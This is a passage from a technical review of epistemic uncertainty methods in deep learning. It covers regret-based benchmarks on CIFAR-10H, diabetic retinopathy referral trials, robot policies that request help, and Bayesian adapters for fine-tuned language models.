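The Bayesian network did far better than the ordinary network on digits when entropy was the score. Much of that advantage disappeared when the ordinary network used the neighbour score, which needs no sampling. Applying the neighbour score to the Bayesian network's average class scores gave the best overall results on digits, with an average of 0.94 for 1,000 training images.

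The comparison has other weaknesses. Raina and Schmah trained the ordinary digit network by maximum likelihood, without weight decay. With 500 training images, it classified only 84% of test digits correctly, compared with 93% for the Bayesian network, so some of the gain in detection may come from better regularisation. They also multiplied the KL term by 0.1 on digits, which gave the Bayesian networks a cold posterior. They did not include an ensemble, so the results do not show whether five ordinary networks would have done as well.

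On CIFAR-10, mutual information did much worse than entropy. For photographs of textures, its AUROC was 0.56, little better than chance. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior, since the digit networks had a more flexible one. The two experiments also differ in architecture, pretraining and images, so the cause is unclear.

### Regret as a test

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared epistemic uncertainty directly with regret for fourteen methods. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of labels for an input and $q$ the model's prediction, the regret under the logarithmic loss is

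$$-\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\log_2 q(y\mid x)+\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\log_2 p^*(y\mid x)=\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\log_2\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} .$$

The first term is the expected loss of the model, which Paplhám and colleagues call the risk. The second subtracts the aleatoric part.

Most datasets have one label per image, which is not enough to estimate $p^*$. Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on a blurry photograph, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is 1 bit whichever label is recorded, but the regret is zero. On a second photograph everyone sees a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The loss is 0.86 bits, and all of it is regret. Someone with only one label per photograph would think the model did worse on the first.

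CIFAR-10H solves this by providing about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues used the share of labels for each class as $p^*$. They also used a set of faces whose ages many people had guessed, and eight datasets from a collection called DCIC, with subjects such as plankton, trees and microscope images.

Their test asks how well an uncertainty score orders the images by regret. One accepts the images with the lowest scores, averages their regret, and repeats this for every possible number of accepted images. The mean of these averages, $A$, is then rescaled:

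$$\text{ordering error}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{perfect}}}{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{perfect}}} .$$

The error is rescaled so that a perfect ordering has an error of 0 and a random one an error of 1. This is necessary because the methods make different predictions and so have different amounts of regret to order.

Paplhám and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and ranked the methods separately for each task. The ranking by regret correlated at only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of CIFAR-100 images, and at 0.04 with the ranking by detection of more distant images such as digits and textures. Random variation between training runs can't explain these weak correlations, since rankings by regret from different runs correlated at 0.93. With other losses, the correlation between the regret and detection rankings ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. It was also weak on most DCIC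 datasets, with a median of 0.21, but stronger for the faces, at 0.64 and 0.47.

### Different tasks, different best scores

Even a perfect estimate of regret would not win every benchmark, because each task has a different best score.

- For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the best score is the density ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which compares how common an input is in the unfamiliar collection and in the ordinary data. By a classical theorem of statistics, no other score detects more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The labels play no part in it.
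- For active learning with one new label, the best score is the expected reduction in error over all inputs after retraining. A label for a very rare kind of image may reduce this total little, even if the current regret on that image is large.
- For selective prediction, where a model abstains on some inputs to make fewer errors on the rest, the best score is the risk, which includes label noise.
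- For finding the errors that better knowledge would remove, the best score is the regret of the current model at that input.

Paplhám and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional regression problem where they could compute every score exactly and the model class contained the truth. Each score selected a fifth of the inputs. The risk selected the noisiest region, the density ratio selected a region with little training data, and the regret selected the places where the prediction was wrong. The risk and regret sets shared only 26% of their combined inputs, and the risk set shared at most 1% with the sets for detection and active learning.

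They also used the true regret to choose images for labelling. On the DCIC datasets, this lowered accuracy by a median of 0.2% compared with choosing at random when each new image came with all its human labels, and by 4.0% when it came with one. For estimating ages, it reduced the error by 2.8% and 7.5%, respectively. In a comparison of 31 ways of choosing labels on CIFAR-10, success depended mainly on how low the retrained networks' regret was, and hardly on how well their uncertainty ranked images by regret.

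In contrast, the ranking by selective prediction had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by regret on CIFAR-10H. Regret made up 69% of the risk there, and regret and risk ordered the images almost identically. This depends on the data and the networks, so it may not hold elsewhere. On one of the tree datasets, training on the full set of human labels reduced the share of regret to 23% and the correlation between the two rankings to 0.25.

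CIFAR-10H is also a poor test of whether a method can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because risk and regret are closely related on it. For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate ranked images by regret at least as well as the epistemic estimate did. Even good estimates could produce this result, since the true noise and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.87.

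### The limits of human labels

Fifty labels give a rough estimate of $p^*$. If the true share of a class is one half, the estimate has a standard error of 0.07. Even if all fifty people agree, up to about 6% of a larger group might disagree. Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of randomness in the outcome, because the animal in a blurry photo is still either a cat or a dog.

Paplhám and colleagues add that their measure of regret includes errors from the model class and training as well as from limited data, and that they used one architecture per dataset. A larger gap for a warning system is that they measured regret on test images from the same source as the training images, so their results don't show that disagreement tracks regret on scans from a new hospital.

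Synthetic labels avoid some of these problems. *A Ground-Truth Framework* kept the inputs of thirteen real tabular datasets but generated the labels from known distributions over functions, so the correct epistemic uncertainty was known at every input. Across seventeen methods, the average rank correlation between the estimated and correct uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. All the methods tracked the variance of the exact posterior more closely than the full expected regret, which also includes the error of the model's mean prediction.

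The same paper tested whether models trained on the chemistry of white wines could recognise red ones. The second column of the table uses only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data.

| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Laplace | 0.93 | 0.42 |
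| Distance from the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |

For all wines, a simple distance measure did as well as any method, and the methods' detection ranking closely matched their ranking by correct epistemic uncertainty. When distance no longer helped, the two rankings were nearly unrelated. A detection benchmark can therefore favour different methods depending on which unfamiliar inputs it contains.

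### Where the methods stand

The next table shows Paplhám and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10H for each method's epistemic estimate. Remaining regret is the average regret of the accepted images before rescaling, so it depends on the predictions as well as on how the estimate ranks the images. Three of the methods estimate uncertainty without sampling weights. DDU measures how unusual an image's internal features are, SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, and an evidential network directly outputs a distribution over class probabilities.

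| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Ordering error | Remaining regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 95.9% | 0.902 | 0.478 | 0.20 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89.1% | 0.831 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.8% | 0.872 | 0.476 | 0.28 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% of units off | 94.9% | 0.834 | 0.540 | 0.28 |
| SWAG | 90.0% | 0.822 | 0.246 | 0.16 |
| SNGP | 94.6% | 0.816 | 0.370 | 0.18 |
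| DDU | 95.2% | 0.899 | 0.438 | 0.22 |
| Evidential network | 90.3% | 0.861 | 0.153 | 1.17 |

The ordering error is not enough by itself to evaluate a method. The evidential network had the lowest ordering error but by far the most remaining regret, because its predicted probabilities were poor.

Mean-field inference no longer looks as weak as it did in 2019. It ranked inputs by regret better than the ensemble did, though its predictions were much less accurate. Paplhám and colleagues compared the methods across ten datasets by measuring how close each came to the best possible trade-offs between risk, regret and the number of accepted inputs. Mean-field inference came closer than the ensemble on six datasets, tied on one and did worse on three, mostly by small margins. It needs only one training run, but each prediction here used 20 sampled networks, compared with five for the ensemble.

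On CIFAR-10H, SWAG had less remaining regret than the ensemble but was six percentage points less accurate. It took 240 passes over the data, 40 more than ordinary training, while the ensemble took 1,000. However, SWAG used 30 networks for each prediction, and on seven of the eight DCIC datasets it was farther from the best trade-offs than the ensemble was.

The last-layer Laplace approximation ordered regret as well as the ensemble did and was slightly worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images. Dropout did worse than the ensemble in every column. Both methods need much less compute than the ensemble because each uses a single trained network and, in this version of dropout, all 20 samples share one pass through the earlier layers.

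No Bayesian method in these comparisons reliably beats a deep ensemble. The clearest exception is fine-tuning language models, where Seligmann and colleagues found ensembles weak. But the ensemble's strength does not come mainly from the disagreement between its members. When Paplhám and colleagues counted only wrong choices of class, that disagreement had an ordering error of 0.347, while the ensemble's total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, had an ordering error of 0.066, the lowest for any method and type of estimate.

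## Trials in medicine, robotics and language models

Benchmarks measure the quality of uncertainty estimates, but operators mainly care whether the estimates lead to better decisions. When Wenzel and colleagues reported the cold-posterior effect in early 2020, they noted that nobody had publicised an industrial deployment of a Bayesian neural network. In *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2024), Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues cite research applications in fields from drug discovery to autonomous driving, but concede that adoption has been "sluggish". In 2026, Sommer and Rügamer still described the promise of principled uncertainty for neural networks as "unfulfilled". Some companies may use such methods without announcing it. The public evidence discussed here comes from trials that imitate a real decision with stored data or in simulation.

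### Referring eye scans to a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. The damage is visible in photographs of the back of the eye, so a network could screen the photographs and pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Filos and colleagues (2019) turned this task into a benchmark in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They were concerned that researchers were choosing methods by their results on small datasets, which could favour methods that do not suit large networks.

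*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended the benchmark to more methods and a larger network, ResNet-50. The network predicts whether an eye has at least moderate retinopathy, the level at which international guidelines call for a specialist. The photographs with the most uncertain predictions go to a doctor, and the benchmark scores the network only on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, the network's score should improve as more photographs go to the doctor.

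The researchers trained the networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States and tested them on 42,670 more from the same source. They also tested them on 2,929 photographs from India, taken with different equipment and not used for tuning. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | US AUC, none referred | US AUC, 70% referred | Indian AUC, none referred | Indian AUC, 70% referred | Indian accuracy, none referred | Indian accuracy, 70% referred |
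|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 55.4% | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 67.4% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field | 83.3% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 85.4% | 89.2% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 87.0% | 94.0% |

Without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Nearly all also met the British health service's minimum standard for automated screening on the Indian photographs, so a hospital that looked only at these figures would probably have approved the system. But when the Indian photographs with the most uncertain predictions went to a doctor, the AUC on the rest fell sharply for the single network, dropout and the deep ensemble.

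A network can have good accuracy but a poor AUC. Suppose 100 photographs remain after referral, 88 of healthy eyes and 12 of diseased ones, and the network confidently classifies them all as healthy. Its accuracy is 88%, but its AUC may be close to 50%, and no doctor sees the 12 patients who need treatment.

Judged by accuracy, the methods' uncertainty was more useful on the Indian photographs than Band and colleagues conclude. They found most methods no better than choosing at random. The deep ensemble misclassified about 366 of the 2,929 photographs. Referring a random half would leave about 183 of these errors, while referring the most uncertain half left about 111. For the single network, the improvement over random referral was small, from 202 remaining errors to 182.

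In the second test, Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe cases. Uncertainty worked better here, and accuracy rose steadily as more cases were referred. Monte Carlo dropout classified all the remaining cases correctly once about half had gone to the doctor, while the single network needed a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher. Mean-field inference, the most reliable single model under the change of country, now made many errors with low uncertainty, so the best method for one kind of shift can be a poor choice for another. The severity test contains only diseased eyes, so a network that called every eye diseased would score 100%.

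Band and colleagues ranked the photographs by total uncertainty, because noise and ignorance can both cause errors. This makes sense for a clinic, but it means the benchmark does not isolate the contribution of epistemic uncertainty.

### Robots that ask for help

A vision-language-action policy is a network that controls a robot. It receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put the mug on the plate", and outputs a short sequence of movements. It learns from demonstrations, so it should ideally signal that it needs help in situations the demonstrations do not cover. One method trains two policies and measures how much their planned movements differ, so it is a deep ensemble with two members.

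Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested whether a single trained policy is enough to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They compare the policy's internal features for a new situation with its features for situations from the demonstrations. Their score is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on these features rather than on raw inputs. The score is 1 far from every demonstration, about 0.75 when one demonstration is close enough for the kernel to be 0.5 and all others are far away, and almost zero at a demonstration itself. The calculation uses no record of which movements succeeded, so the score measures only how well the demonstrations cover a situation. The method places no distribution over the weights and leaves the policy unchanged.

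The experiments used SmolVLA, a small policy, on ten simulated household tasks. One version of the score used features from the part of the network that processes images and language, and the other used features from the part that generates movements. The table shows how well each score ranked starting situations within a task by the policy's chance of failure. For the column on changed inputs, Keller and colleagues altered the policy's inputs, for example by covering a camera or rewording the instruction.

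| Score | Policies needed | Failure AUROC, standard starts | Failure AUROC, changed inputs | Computing time for 500 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, image and language features | 1 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.8 minutes |
| Kernel variance, movement features | 1 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 8.9 minutes |
| Disagreement between two policies | 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 38.8 minutes |

On standard starts, none of the scores predicted outcomes much better than chance. This is partly because repeated runs from the same start often differed in whether they succeeded, so even a perfect score could not have predicted every outcome.

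The scores looked much better when Keller and colleagues compared average uncertainty with success across whole tasks. The rank correlation between low uncertainty and success was 0.77 for the image and language version and 0.75 for the two policies. However, the number of demonstrations of each task had a correlation of 0.82 with success. Most of the apparent skill therefore came from distinguishing tasks with many demonstrations from tasks with few. That is still useful when no count is available, as with a robot in a new kitchen.

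Keller and colleagues also tested two decisions. In the first, the robot used its uncertainty to request new demonstrations. After 15 rounds of requests and training, policies guided by the image and language score succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 62% for two-policy disagreement and 55% for random requests. Each method had only three training runs, so the difference between 66% and 62% could be due to chance. Over the whole process, the kernel score added about 15 minutes of computation, compared with about 15 hours for the two-policy method.

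In the second, the robot handed uncertain situations to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. On the changed inputs, referral based on the movement score reached 0.46 and referral based on two-policy disagreement reached 0.40, on a scale where 0 is random referral within each task and 1 is perfect hindsight. The stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of change, so the trial does not show what would happen with a kind of failure the helper had not been trained on.

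Unfamiliar inputs were not always harmful. Mild image noise raised the wrist-camera score but did not reduce success. When an object hid part of the target, the stronger policy did nine points worse than the original. The image and language score completely missed a three-centimetre error in the gripper's reported position, because the error barely changed the features it used. All the tests used simulation and one kind of policy, and Keller and colleagues did not test whether a warning during a movement would come early enough to prevent a failure.

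### Making a few weights uncertain

Large language models have billions of weights, so sampling or even storing a distribution over all of them is expensive. Most Bayesian work on these models therefore concerns fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns a narrower task from a smaller dataset. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

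$$W=W_0+BA .$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they have only 65,536. Researchers can then apply the usual approximations to this small adapter:

- The Laplace version applies the linearised Laplace approximation to a finished ordinary adapter.
- BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to $A$ and learns a single value for each weight in $B$.
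- ScalaBL places a diagonal scaling between $B$ and $A$ and makes only those scaling factors random, eight per layer at a rank of 8.
- Training-free Bayesianization adds noise to a finished adapter and looks for the largest amount that barely changes its performance on a reference dataset. The width of the distribution then depends on the tolerance chosen as well as on the data.

Fixing the pretrained weights leaves out a large part of the model's epistemic uncertainty. If the model learned something false in pretraining and the fine-tuning data don't cover it, every sampled adapter may repeat the error with the same confidence. Disagreement among the adapters measures uncertainty about how to adapt the model, assuming that everything it learned in pretraining is correct.

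In BLoB, samples of a layer's output for the same input differ only by $B$ times a random vector. With a rank of 8, they can differ in at most 8 of 4,096 independent directions and are identical in the rest, however unusual the input is. Later layers may spread these differences, but they cannot add uncertainty about the pretrained weights $W_0$.

### Llama 3 and a text in Samoan

*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known sampling experiment on a language model. Instead of using adapters, the experiment trained only the last attention layer of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 (218 million weights) on science textbooks, running ten chains of stochastic gradient HMC in parallel. Each model then predicted the missing last word of 100 scientific statements in English, and of the same statements in Samoan, a language absent from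 the textbooks. The AUROC measured how well uncertainty separated the Samoan statements from the English ones.

| Model | Uncertainty score | AUROC | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Entropy | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| One sampling chain | Entropy | 0.85 | 4.28 |
| One sampling chain | Mutual information | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | Entropy | 0.90 | 4.40 |
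| Ten parallel chains | Mutual information | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Epistemic uncertainty from the ten chains gave the clearest separation, but the language loss was slightly worse, at 4.40 rather than 4.20. This means that the model typically gave the correct word a probability about 18% lower. The difference may be partly chance, because results from ordinary fine-tuning varied by 0.14 between runs.

Two thirds of the improvement in AUROC, from 0.80 to 0.90, came without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Duffield and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary deep ensemble of ten networks. They point out that with a lot of data, the noise that distinguishes their parallel chains from an ensemble becomes very small, so an ensemble might have done just as well. Detecting Samoan is also an easy test, because a simple language identifier could do it.

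The single chain shows that epistemic uncertainty can mislead if it isn't checked. Its AUROC of 0.17 is far below chance, which means its samples' predictions differed more on the familiar English than on the Samoan. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain never left a single peak, and that its samples were too similar for their predictions to differ where they should.

### Larger models and medical images

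Newer studies use adapters on larger models. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) control each adapter matrix through a smaller random matrix whose distribution can be more flexible than a Gaussian. On mathematics problems, their method reduced calibration error from 12.2 to 5.8 percentage points in a model with 14 billion weights, and from 9.0 to 6.3 points in a model with 30 billion weights, of which about three billion are active at a time. Accuracy rose by about one point in the smaller model and stayed the same in the larger one.

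They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on elementary science questions and tested it on harder subjects. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points. Temperature scaling, the simple baseline, divides all of a network's scores by one constant.

| Method | Elementary science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 9.8 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
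| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Laplace | 3.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

All four corrections helped a great deal, but the Bayesian methods did not consistently beat the single constant. In law, where the model answered only 38% of questions correctly, even the best result left an average gap of 16.5 points between confidence and accuracy.

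Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, argue that many earlier tests could not have shown a benefit from Bayesian methods. On one popular set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so an adapter had little to learn or be uncertain about. On another standard set of questions, temperature scaling was about as good as the recent Bayesian methods at every model size. On a reasoning task, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated when there were few training examples, but this advantage disappeared as the dataset grew.

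In a recent test, researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight model to answer questions about radiology scans, then added increasing noise to the test scans. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, models with ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, while those using BLoB, ScalaBL, training-free Bayesianization or the Laplace version were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

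A clinic needs a method to be more uncertain about its wrong answers than about its correct ones. An increase in uncertainty about wrong answers is not enough, because a method that lowers confidence everywhere would produce it too. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve the choice of scans for referral, even if it improves calibration. A referral test like the one for retinopathy would therefore distinguish the methods better.

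Samplawski and colleagues did test one decision, which examples to label. The model had to match graphs to equations, starting with ten labelled examples and adding ten at a time. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace gave better probabilities than ordinary adapters. But each method learned from the examples it had selected, so the result may reflect better learning from few examples as much as better selection. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL did well because it has few random weights, which limits overfitting.

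### The case for wider use and the obstacles

Papamarkou and 24 colleagues argue that large models make Bayesian methods more necessary, because these models give confident wrong answers and people increasingly use them for decisions in which errors have serious consequences. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty would let a system defer to an expert or wait for more data. The researchers expect particular benefits in fine-tuning, where data are often scarce, and in sciences such as chemistry, where each experiment is expensive and uncertainty can guide the choice of the next one.

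The trials partly support this case. Bayesian adapters helped when data were scarce, and uncertainty helped robots choose demonstrations. The evidence for deferring to experts is more mixed, because the retinopathy networks failed in the very situation where a hospital would want them to defer.

Papamarkou and colleagues also compare the Bayesian approach with conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled examples to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. That guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Bayesian methods instead require a suitable prior and model, which an operator can't easily check for an unfamiliar source.

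They stress computational demands more than any other obstacle. They consider showing that Bayesian deep learning can work in realistic settings with little computation one of the most important open problems, and they report that scientists with demanding applications still prefer Gaussian processes. Adapters have greatly reduced the computation needed for training. Lin and colleagues' method took only 1.2 times as long to train as an ordinary adapter, but predictions took 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four. In their comparison, BLoB took 6.3 times as long with four samples. Samplawski and colleagues found that the Laplace version's memory use grew steeply with model size.

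Tuning adds to the computation required. Band and colleagues tried more than 400 configurations and used over 100 days of computation on Google's specialised chips. Sommer and Rügamer observe that engineers tend to use approximate methods in their most basic form, because each refinement brings more settings to adjust. Simpler alternatives to Bayesian methods are therefore hard to replace. For calibrated probabilities on familiar data, Samplawski and colleagues recommend fitting one constant. For unfamiliar inputs, a distance in feature space may be enough, as in the robot trial.

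### Rare and novel situations

A trial can show that a method fails, as when several methods that had looked reliable on American photographs failed on Indian ones. It can also estimate how many cases a doctor would have to review, provided that future patients resemble those in the test.

Success is harder to establish when the dangerous situation is rare. If one eye in 100,000 has an unusual condition that confuses the network, a test set of 42,670 photographs has about a two-in-three chance of containing no example of it. Collecting such cases deliberately helps, but researchers need many of them. Even if a system gives a warning in all of 300 independent examples, its true rate of missed warnings could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to the kind of case collected.

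Artificial changes have a similar limit. Keller and colleagues could only test changes they had thought of, such as covering a camera or rewording an instruction, and a score that works on those may still fail on a fault that nobody anticipated.

Many changes in practice are easier to understand, and a small local trial can show a lot about them. Band and colleagues set aside 733 labelled Indian photographs for experiments that allowed some data from the new setting. If a hospital referred half of a sample that size, the measured accuracy on the rest would have a standard error of under two percentage points. A sample of several hundred would probably also have revealed the fall in the single network's AUC from 92% to 55% before any patient depended on the system.
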